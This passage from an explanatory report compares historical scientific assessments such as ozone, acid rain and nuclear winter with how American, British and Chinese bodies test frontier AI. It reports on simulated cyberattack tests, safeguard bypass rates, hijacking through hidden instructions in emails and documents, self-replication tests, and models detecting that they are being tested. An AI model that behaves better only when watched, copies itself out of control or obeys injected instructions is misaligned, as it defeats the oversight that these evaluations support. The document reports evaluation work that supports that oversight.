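| Rivals | United States and Britain against the Soviet Union | United States and Soviet Union | United States and European Community | Canada against the United States; Norway and Sweden against Britain | United States and Soviet Union; later United States and China |
| Separate data? | Partly; the UN committee pooled what governments supplied | No; Soviet scientists used Western smoke figures | Not at first, but yes for the Antarctic hole | No; the scientists pooled their evidence | Yes for Soviet evidence from past climates; mostly shared later |
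| Separate models? | Shared for health effects; rival formulas for detecting tests | Partly | Similar models | Mostly shared | Yes at first; mostly shared later |
| Sponsors with different interests? | Yes in the UN committee; no for the 1956 studies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding against a sponsor's interest? | Yes for Washington and London, less so for Moscow | Not for Moscow; awkward for Washington | Yes for governments with CFC industries | Yes for British power stations and the American government | Yes for the United States and China, hardly for the Soviet Union |
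| Direct measurement? | Yes for fallout, no for deaths from it | Only of parts, such as smoke from large fires | Yes | Yes | Yes for temperature |
| Cost of restraint | Modest by 1963, because underground tests stayed legal | High | Low once substitutes were in sight | Moderate | Very high |
| Restraint that followed | Moratorium, 1958–61; partial ban, 1963 | Arms treaties of 1987 and 1991, probably for other reasons | 50% cut agreed in 1987, full phase-out in 1990 | British decisions of 1986 and 1988; American law of 1990 | Voluntary pledges in 2014 and 2015, while world emissions kept rising |

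### Conditions for being believed

The Antarctic ozone hole supports the case for separate data, since a British ground instrument and an American satellite both found it. But when Soviet engineers measured a large test explosion in Kirgizia in 1960, their separate data did little to persuade the Americans, who could not check the readings.

Openly sharing raw data might have helped. This worked in Geneva in 1958, when Western records of real tests changed Soviet minds about sound waves, but failed in 1959, when the two delegations derived different formulas from the new Nevada readings. Raw data can convince a rival that the numbers weren't invented, but the two sides still have to agree on which data to use.

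A measurement that outsiders can repeat is better still, because they don't have to trust anyone's records. Any competent team can take mud from a Norwegian lake and count the diatoms in it. Even so, measurements settled only what had already happened. Canadian and American scientists agreed about the lakes already damaged but not about how much sulphate others would tolerate, and the expensive decisions depended on that prediction. This condition still has the best record of the four. By contrast, nobody can measure a whole nuclear winter, and scientists still disagree about it after more than forty years.

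A study can be more credible when its findings hurt its sponsor. Britain's power and coal industries paid for SWAP, a study of acid rain, so Norwegians had little reason to suspect the sponsors of buying a result that blamed British emissions. But people also believe findings that suit the sponsor, as Sagan and Gorbachev did when they accepted the Soviet work on nuclear winter.

Clark and colleagues came to think that the process of making an assessment matters more than the finished report. This fits what happened at Geneva, where Western delegates changed their minds about Soviet intentions while arguing over instruments. It also poses a problem for parallel assessments, because teams that never meet learn nothing about each other, but frequent meetings make them less independent.

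### Conditions for being acted on

Clark and colleagues also concluded that an assessment can be credible, relevant and legitimate and still have no influence. The American government's own reviewers favoured action on acid rain in 1983, seven years before Congress required it.

#### Harm at home

States should be readier to act when the danger falls on the state that causes it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, uses this to explain why the United States led the world on ozone and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He compares what prominent analysts expected each treaty to do for Americans:

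| | Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefit if it acted alone | $1,373 billion | about zero |
| Benefit if all parties complied | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit per dollar if all complied | about $170 | about 4 cents |

The Kyoto figures come from one influential analysis, by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, and other economists put the damage from warming much higher. The figures also measure the effects of the treaty rather than the overall danger from warming. Kyoto set no limits for developing countries, and Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that it would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Sunstein argues that American politicians had a rough sense of the numbers, but he does not vouch for the numbers themselves. His claim is more plausible than the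 claim that senators read the analysis. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that the comparison plays down important differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

Nuclear winter counts against this condition, because both governments kept large arsenals despite the risk to their own harvests. Perhaps leaders who expected never to use their weapons did not see the harm as a reason not to own them.

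#### Substitutes

CFCs are the usual example of practical substitutes making restraint possible, but the partial test ban fits too, because weapons scientists had learned to test underground. In the late 1970s, substitutes were not enough to persuade the European Community to follow the American ban on CFC aerosols. After the ban took effect in 1978, American production of CFCs for aerosols fell by nearly 95% at little cost, so Europeans could see that the switch was feasible. But European companies wanted to protect their markets, and industry warned that tens of thousands of jobs would be lost.

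Substitutes also made it affordable for rich countries to pay poorer ones, partly through technical help, not to build CFC industries. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the likely victims of climate change, by contrast, are relatively poor, so they can't pay the wealthy emitters to stop.

#### An agreed threshold

If everyone knows exactly where disaster begins, each state can see that its own contribution might decide whether it happens. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports laboratory games in which fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players did not know how bad crossing it would be.

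Another of their experiments varied how precisely the players knew the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes it. Groups of ten played one round. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip anyone bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15.

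Suppose a group is on course to buy 150 chips and one player considers skipping a €1 chip. If the threshold is exactly 150, skipping it costs that player €15.05. If the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, one missing chip raises the chance of disaster by only about one in 20. The expected loss is then €0.75 plus the missing €0.05, so a selfish player keeps the euro. The same calculation for each version of the game predicts the results fairly well:

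| Threshold | Expected loss from skipping a €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Governments learn about a danger gradually, so Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round game in which some groups got a more precise estimate of the threshold halfway through. An estimate with a margin of 10% either way helped, though not reliably, and few environmental forecasts are that precise. A 30% margin was too wide to help.

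Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. Estimates of how much sulphur soils could tolerate may have helped persuade Britain to accept deeper cuts in 1988, but governments agreed to halve CFC production without agreeing on any safe level. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but Hurlstone and colleagues stress that scientists have not located a dangerous threshold there.

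#### Talks already under way

The Würzburg comparison of ozone models was immediately useful because negotiators were about to meet. In North America, treaty talks helped divide the acid rain work groups along national lines. The difference may lie in what the diplomats wanted from the scientists. At Würzburg, the modellers calculated what each proposed cut would do and left the choice to others. The Canadians wanted the work groups to endorse a limit, which could have become an obligation costing billions of dollars.

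#### Climate change and fallout compared

Scientific agreement on climate change meets most of the conditions for credibility. Temperatures are measured around the world, researchers share their data, early Soviet forecasts used a different method, and governments with large coal industries have published unwelcome findings. But few of the conditions for restraint are met, because much of the harm falls on other countries or later generations, substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive when negotiations began, and nobody knows exactly where the worst dangers start.

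The case of fallout was nearly the reverse. Scientists could not agree on the size of the harm, but the debris fell on the testing states as well as everyone else, those states could test underground instead, and negotiators had been working for years. This suggests that once leaders accept that a danger is real, a more exact estimate of it may matter less than an easier way to avoid it.

### How far five cases can go

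Five cases are too few to isolate the effects of eight conditions, which can combine in 256 ways even if each is simply present or absent. The conditions also affect one another. When DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, restraint became cheaper, and the company also had less reason to dispute the science. *Governing the Invisible Commons*, a study of the Montreal Protocol, lists the small number of producers, advances in science and available substitutes among the things that helped, but no one can test what would have happened without one of them. Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from two treaties, and that warning largely applies to five cases as well.

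These cases are also famous, several of them because a treaty followed. Historians have less reason to write about dangers that scientists on both sides dismissed, or dangers they agreed on that were then forgotten. Leaving out such cases could make scientific agreement look more effective than it is.

Restraint is also hard to measure. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, but by 1997 they had already fallen to about 70% of that level. A count of treaties would include that promise, although it required no cut. Changes within a single case, such as DuPont's reversal on CFCs in March 1988, are usually better evidence than comparisons between cases.

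### What a single report can hide

In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues examined how scientists reached conclusions in assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. The book reports no fraud and little reason to doubt the results overall. But the scientists were more likely to underestimate a threat than to exaggerate it, partly because they felt they had to present a single view.

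*Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, published in Scientific American, explains the problem with an example. Most experts think some quantity lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can accept the range from 1 to 10, so that is what the report gives. Leaving out the minority's estimate can seriously understate the risk. Suppose the quantity is damage, the majority's best guess is 5, and the minority has a one-in-ten chance of being right about 100. The expected damage is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, almost three times the majority's figure.

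Something similar happened in the IPCC's 2007 report. Nearly all the experts agreed that warming could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate. Some thought this was very far off, others thought it might happen sooner, and some thought the data were too poor for any short-term estimate. The report described the long-run risk because they could all agree on it. The researchers say the estimates it did offer were almost certainly too low.

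Concern for reputation also encourages low estimates, because many scientists expect to lose credibility if they overstate a threat and to lose little if they understate it. The organisers of some ozone assessments left out Sherwood Rowland, who had helped discover the danger, because they feared his political statements would make the results look biased. Oreskes, in *Downplaying the Pace of Arctic Warming*, warns that low estimates can make people think they have more time than they do.

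Scientists do not always underestimate risks. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the researcher Amber Kerr says that predictions of the overall pace of warming have been broadly accurate since at least 1990. Both views can be right, because average temperature is easier to forecast than the collapse of an ice sheet. Joint work can also correct exaggeration. The SCOPE committee, for example, discounted an extreme Soviet forecast of how plants would fare after a nuclear war.

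A joint report can show disagreement. Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend that scientists explain their differences and stop treating consensus as a goal. The IPCC now asks authors to state how confident they are in each conclusion, so they can all agree to print a low-confidence warning about a severe outcome. But they still have to agree to include it, and a government that dislikes the warning has a say in the summary.

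Separate reports can preserve a minority view when the minority works for another government. The IPCC's science group rejected Soviet forecasts based on past climates, but scientists later used past climates to check computer models. The separate American and Canadian conclusions of 1983 showed readers where the two sides disagreed, which a compromise figure for sulphate would have hidden.

Separate assessments let governments choose the report they like, as European opponents of CFC controls did with the British one. The Würzburg scientists reduced this problem by publishing the results of several models side by side without reconciling them.

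## What American, British and Chinese testing bodies have found about AI

State-backed bodies in the United States, Britain and China now test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. American and British findings about cyberattacks agree closely, but the two governments did some of that work together. China has no single counterpart to the American and British institutes, and Chinese researchers take some of their tests from the West. The three countries have measured such different things about biological misuse and loss of human control that it is hard to tell whether their findings agree.

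### The testing bodies

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It published its evaluations of Chinese models under that name, but is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and assessing the AI of "adversary" countries. Developers cooperate voluntarily. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow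 testing before release.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models since November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). It has agreements with companies including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, according to its director, Beaumont, in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025). For its first two years, the institute gave its results mainly to the government and AI companies (UK AISI, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*).

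In China, several organisations share this work. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents the country in international discussions of AI safety, but it is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a testing laboratory. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models and builds its own. It wrote a framework for managing AI risks with Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise in Beijing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, also runs tests.

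| Organisation | Standing | Money and staff | Access to unreleased models | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Office within NIST, without regulatory powers | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | By voluntary agreement | Commerce Department |
| UK AISI | Part of a ministry, without regulatory powers | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | By voluntary agreement | Science ministers |
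| China AI Safety and Development Association | Coalition of institutions | Not public | No known arrangement | Its member institutions |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed nonprofit | No public figure for safety testing | Its own models | Its government backers |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | Not public | No known arrangement | Its own management |

Chinese regulators have more legal power over unreleased models than CAISI or UK AISI do. Since August 2023, a company has had to register its model and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. The American and British bodies do look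 for catastrophic dangers, but they need a company's consent to test its model before release.

### How testers measure dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, or can act outside human control. Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they build a safe substitute, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and score how far it gets. They run the test several times because a model that fails once may succeed the next time.

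The testing bodies usually study a model's abilities and its safeguards separately. They may ask the developer to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so they can find out what the model could do. They also test it with the filters on and try to get around them, to find out what a member of the public could get from it. Uplift studies are another method, and compare how well people do a task with and without AI. NIST has published draft guidance on these studies and is taking comments until February 2027.

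#### A simulated attack on a company

In July 2026 the American and British bodies tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes).

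Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The older Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most successful American models had completed it six and seven times.

One success in ten may be worse than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If the true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of one in three would succeed at most once in about 10% of ten-attempt tests.

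Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no defenders and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. The designers also deliberately left a route through it. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access.

#### From scores to months

The testers also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real security flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The model can capture up to 16 "flags" per flaw, depending on how powerful its exploit is, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.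 The score is the percentage of flags captured, so Kimi K3's 32% means it captured roughly five of the 16 for a typical flaw.

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 21% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | 38% | CAISI |
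| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | 57% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic (US) | 78% | Z.ai |

The two scores for GLM-5.2 show that repeating the test can produce a three-point gap. The models differed more clearly on the highest outcome, running any code they chose. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20.

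CAISI puts models on a common scale with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 200 points higher has odds of 10^(200/400), or about 3.2 to 1, which is a 76% chance. Testers can then find when American models reached a Chinese model's level and express the gap in months.

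### What the tests have found

The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets two thresholds for each danger. A model near the "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger protection and more oversight. Crossing the "red line" means the risk is unacceptable and can halt the model's development or release. In July 2025 the laboratory applied these thresholds to Chinese and American models in a risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The report found that none of the models had crossed a red line.

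The table lists that report alongside CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and two UK AISI publications, *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run.

| Danger | CAISI | UK AISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
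| Cyberattack | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as an American model from February | Leading open-weight models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological misuse | GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than American models did | Models beat PhD-level experts at answering questions in biology and chemistry | Most models might be past the yellow line |
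| Loss of human control | Tested whether outsiders could hijack a model, not whether it would escape control | Success in self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025 | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception |

#### Cyberattacks

CAISI's comparison puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind the American frontier in cyber ability, at the edge of the British range. The gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that the British institute measured through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, a research organisation outside government, gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. The gaps in overall ability are somewhat longer. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month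 gap in April 2026 for a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

The size of the gap limits how much time an American company can gain by holding back a dangerous model. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, whose reported ExploitBench score was only three points lower. Z.ai showed some restraint too, but only briefly. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

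Several organisations then tested GLM-5.3 separately. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 is also more than double the American and British scores for GLM-5.2.

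Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same attacks failed against protected versions of Anthropic's models. Anthropic sells a rival product, so this comparison deserves more caution than the finding about hacking ability, with which Z.ai agrees. But Z.ai had a reason to advertise a capable model. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws, 84.5% to 83.8%, while acknowledging that it was far behind at exploiting them.

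The Shanghai finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks is now out of date. In Britain's tests, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time in 2025, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. UK AISI has since reported that the length of the tasks models can complete alone is doubling every few months, a faster rate than before.

In November 2025, CAICT reported that it had tested 15 code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional training could use the models to produce complete attack code. This is the clearest example of a Chinese finding that goes against China's own interest, since a government-affiliated institute was criticising Chinese companies' products.

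#### Biological misuse

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer than other Chinese models but many more than American models. The test measured whether a model would answer and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave useless instructions would look more dangerous than one that refused.

In the British institute's studies, non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though this was getting harder. Breaking the biological safeguards took about ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later.

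Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that it could not rule out that most models had passed its yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and that a firmer claim would need closer study. The red line in the same framework concerns making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework recommends two American benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, for checking this. WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions, so a high score shows that a model has knowledge, not that it can guide someone through laboratory work.

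The three sets of findings are consistent, but they hardly confirm one another, because no two bodies from different countries have run the same kind of study on the same models. The kind of study matters because a model can know a great deal of biology but refuse to share it, or answer every question but get the answers wrong. For now, the findings together support at most the conclusion that biological misuse deserves serious attention, which is too vague to count as convergence.

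#### Loss of human control

The British and Shanghai bodies have tested self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. The success rate in the British tests rose twelvefold in two years, though the institute thought models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. In Shanghai, most models stayed below the yellow line. The results are compatible because the British tests measured progress on a set of tasks, while the Shanghai tests compared models with a threshold. The Shanghai laboratory's updated report of February 2026 added harder cyberattack scenarios and a self-replication test with limited computing resources.

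Of CAISI's tests, the one closest to loss of control is for hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while working for somebody else. None of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. But hijacking is a different problem from loss of control, because a hijacked model is still under someone's control, though the wrong person's. CAISI's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are cyber, biological and chemical dangers but do not include loss of control.

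China's cybersecurity standards committee made preventing loss of control one of its principles in September 2025, and Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication but has not published the results. Chinese experts still treat loss of control as less well understood than other dangers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report co-led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing today. It says nobody yet understands well what would trigger a catastrophe, and calls for testing before deployment.

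Models can also detect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to doing so at nearly the American rate within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its test scenario was probably fictional. If models behave better when they detect signs of a test, every testing body could wrongly reach the same reassuring conclusion.

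### How independent the findings are

The American and British findings on cyberattacks agree, but they are only partly independent. CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly and have tested unreleased models together, and CAISI ran its version of ExploitBench on Inspect, software that UK AISI created. However, they also use some separate tests and publish separate reports, and UK AISI is not under orders to track competition with China. Its similar estimate of the gap is therefore still some corroboration, and Epoch AI's figure adds a little more.

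Chinese work borrows more heavily from abroad. The Shanghai framework recommends American biology benchmarks, and CAICT's report refers to risk frameworks from the European Union, Britain and major AI companies. Zhang and colleagues write that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic AI risks. Their governments did decide separately, but shared sources make the similarity less surprising. Soviet confirmation of nuclear winter was less surprising for the same reason, because the Soviet scientists used an American atmospheric model.

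Risk assessments are easier to check for AI than for nuclear winter, because anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and repeat the experiment. CAISI, an American government body, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and, to check its set-up, reproduced two scores published by the Chinese company Z.ai, one in science and one in mathematics. It could therefore confirm those scores without having to trust Z.ai.

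Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

| Programming test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2's score as a share of Opus 4.8's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 86% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 69% |

Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, which inflates its scores. That may explain why GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on the private test, though the two tests also involve different work. Keeping the questions secret protects them, but Chinese scientists then can't check the result, just as the Americans could not check the Soviet readings from Kirgizia in 1960.

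Access is also unequal. American testers can download the leading Chinese models, but the leading American models are closed. Chinese researchers can test public versions where the companies allow it, while CAISI has tested versions with the outer safeguards switched off. Beijing therefore has to rely on CAISI's reports for the most worrying scores of American models. Even CAISI and UK AISI depend on the companies for this access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers who give outside assessors non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

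#### What the sponsors want

CAISI's sponsor wants American AI to win. CAISI's mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, and NIST (2026) lists tracking competition with China and encouraging the use of American AI among its focus areas. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, and NIST released the results with a statement from Lutnick that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The evaluation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, for censorship as well as ability.

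A Chinese official could dismiss much of this as advertising. The findings about weak Chinese safeguards suit CAISI's sponsor, which weakens them as evidence even if CAISI's scientists did their work properly. Some results were less convenient for the sponsor. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests and resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models, and British testers found that the Chinese were catching up. However, CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 complied with every request to develop an exploit.

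The American scores are harder to classify. In CAISI's own results, the models most capable of hacking are American. A safety campaigner would read that as a warning, but a Commerce Secretary would read it as a victory, so Beijing can learn little from the scores about whether Washington is worried. In the historical cases, a finding of great danger usually counted against the technology, but the ability that makes an AI model dangerous is often one its developer is selling.

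Chinese bodies have interests too. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models, and China's government wants other countries to adopt Chinese ones, so a report that finds every model below the red line is convenient for both. But the laboratory was equally lenient towards American models, and it admitted that it could not give an all-clear on biology.

### The international network's joint tests

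In November 2024 the American government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

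The network has published results from three joint testing exercises. American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in 2024, which tried out common methods on an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The second tested models in ten languages. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Singapore and Britain led it. The United States did not take part in this exercise, the most relevant of the three, but it remained a member of the network and continued to test models with Britain.

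*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in the three exercises and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. In the third, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the cybersecurity analysis, but there is no record of their running a model. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. A report from many countries is therefore not equivalent to many separate confirmations, since the other members' names would not make its findings more reliable if the leaders had made a mistake in the set-up.

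The exercises are more useful for agreeing on methods. Testers have to choose how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and how to score a partial success, and each choice can change the result. Members can agree on these choices before they disagree about a particular model, roughly as the ozone modellers did at Würzburg.

China is not a member, so it has no part in settling them. It has put its diplomatic effort into its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes how Xi Jinping promoted it in Shanghai in July 2026, promising cooperation across Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and a Cambridge researcher, recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others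 can review it. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

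## Shared AI reports and official talks between the United States and China

China does not belong to the international network of testing institutes, but Chinese scientists help produce two international reports on AI, and some have signed joint warnings with Western colleagues. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. In their public statements, the officials have cited no scientific finding as a reason for these agreements, and none of the agreements limits the training or release of AI models.

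### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a regular report on the science of advanced AI. Britain commissions the report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to IISD, a research institute that follows international negotiations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind current AI, chairs the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025, followed by two short updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026.

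Governments do not choose who writes the International AI Safety Report or approve its text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Governments can each nominate one person to an advisory panel, which comments on technical points and does not endorse any policy. A UK government notice on the *International AI Safety Report* gave this right to 30 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For the second edition, 29 nations used it, including China. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

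This arrangement spares the writers the line-by-line bargaining that weakens the climate panel's summaries. It also makes China's support less informative, because the Chinese government can take part in the report without accepting any of its text, and can then ignore it.

The 2026 edition concluded that the evidence for several risks had "grown substantially", while methods of managing them were "improving but insufficient". Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-backed hackers were already using AI, though it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. It judged that existing systems could not yet escape human control but were improving at the skills they would need. It also warned that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from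 real use.

The experts disagree most about loss of control. In the 2025 edition, some considered it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Ireland's representative also dissented from a 2024 interim version, objecting that its language made humanity's prospects look bleak whatever anyone did. Printing the disagreement is more honest than settling on a middle figure, but it lets a sceptical government side with the experts who see little danger.

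The report reviews other people's research, including results from AI companies and the testing bodies, so it adds little independent evidence. It also becomes outdated quickly. The second edition came out two months before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and six months before the release of GLM-5.3, a nearly equal Chinese model.

### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No country may have more than two members.

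The Assembly approved the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials argued that governing AI was not the UN's business. Two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, joined anyway. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who runs an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business. Bengio is also a member, so the panel is not a fully separate check on the report he chairs.

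The panel's first report informed a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in summer 2026, to which all 193 member states were invited, according to a briefing from Brookings (2026), an American research institute. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, so the panel cannot recommend a limit on training. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it cannot assess the military uses that American and Chinese leaders have discussed.

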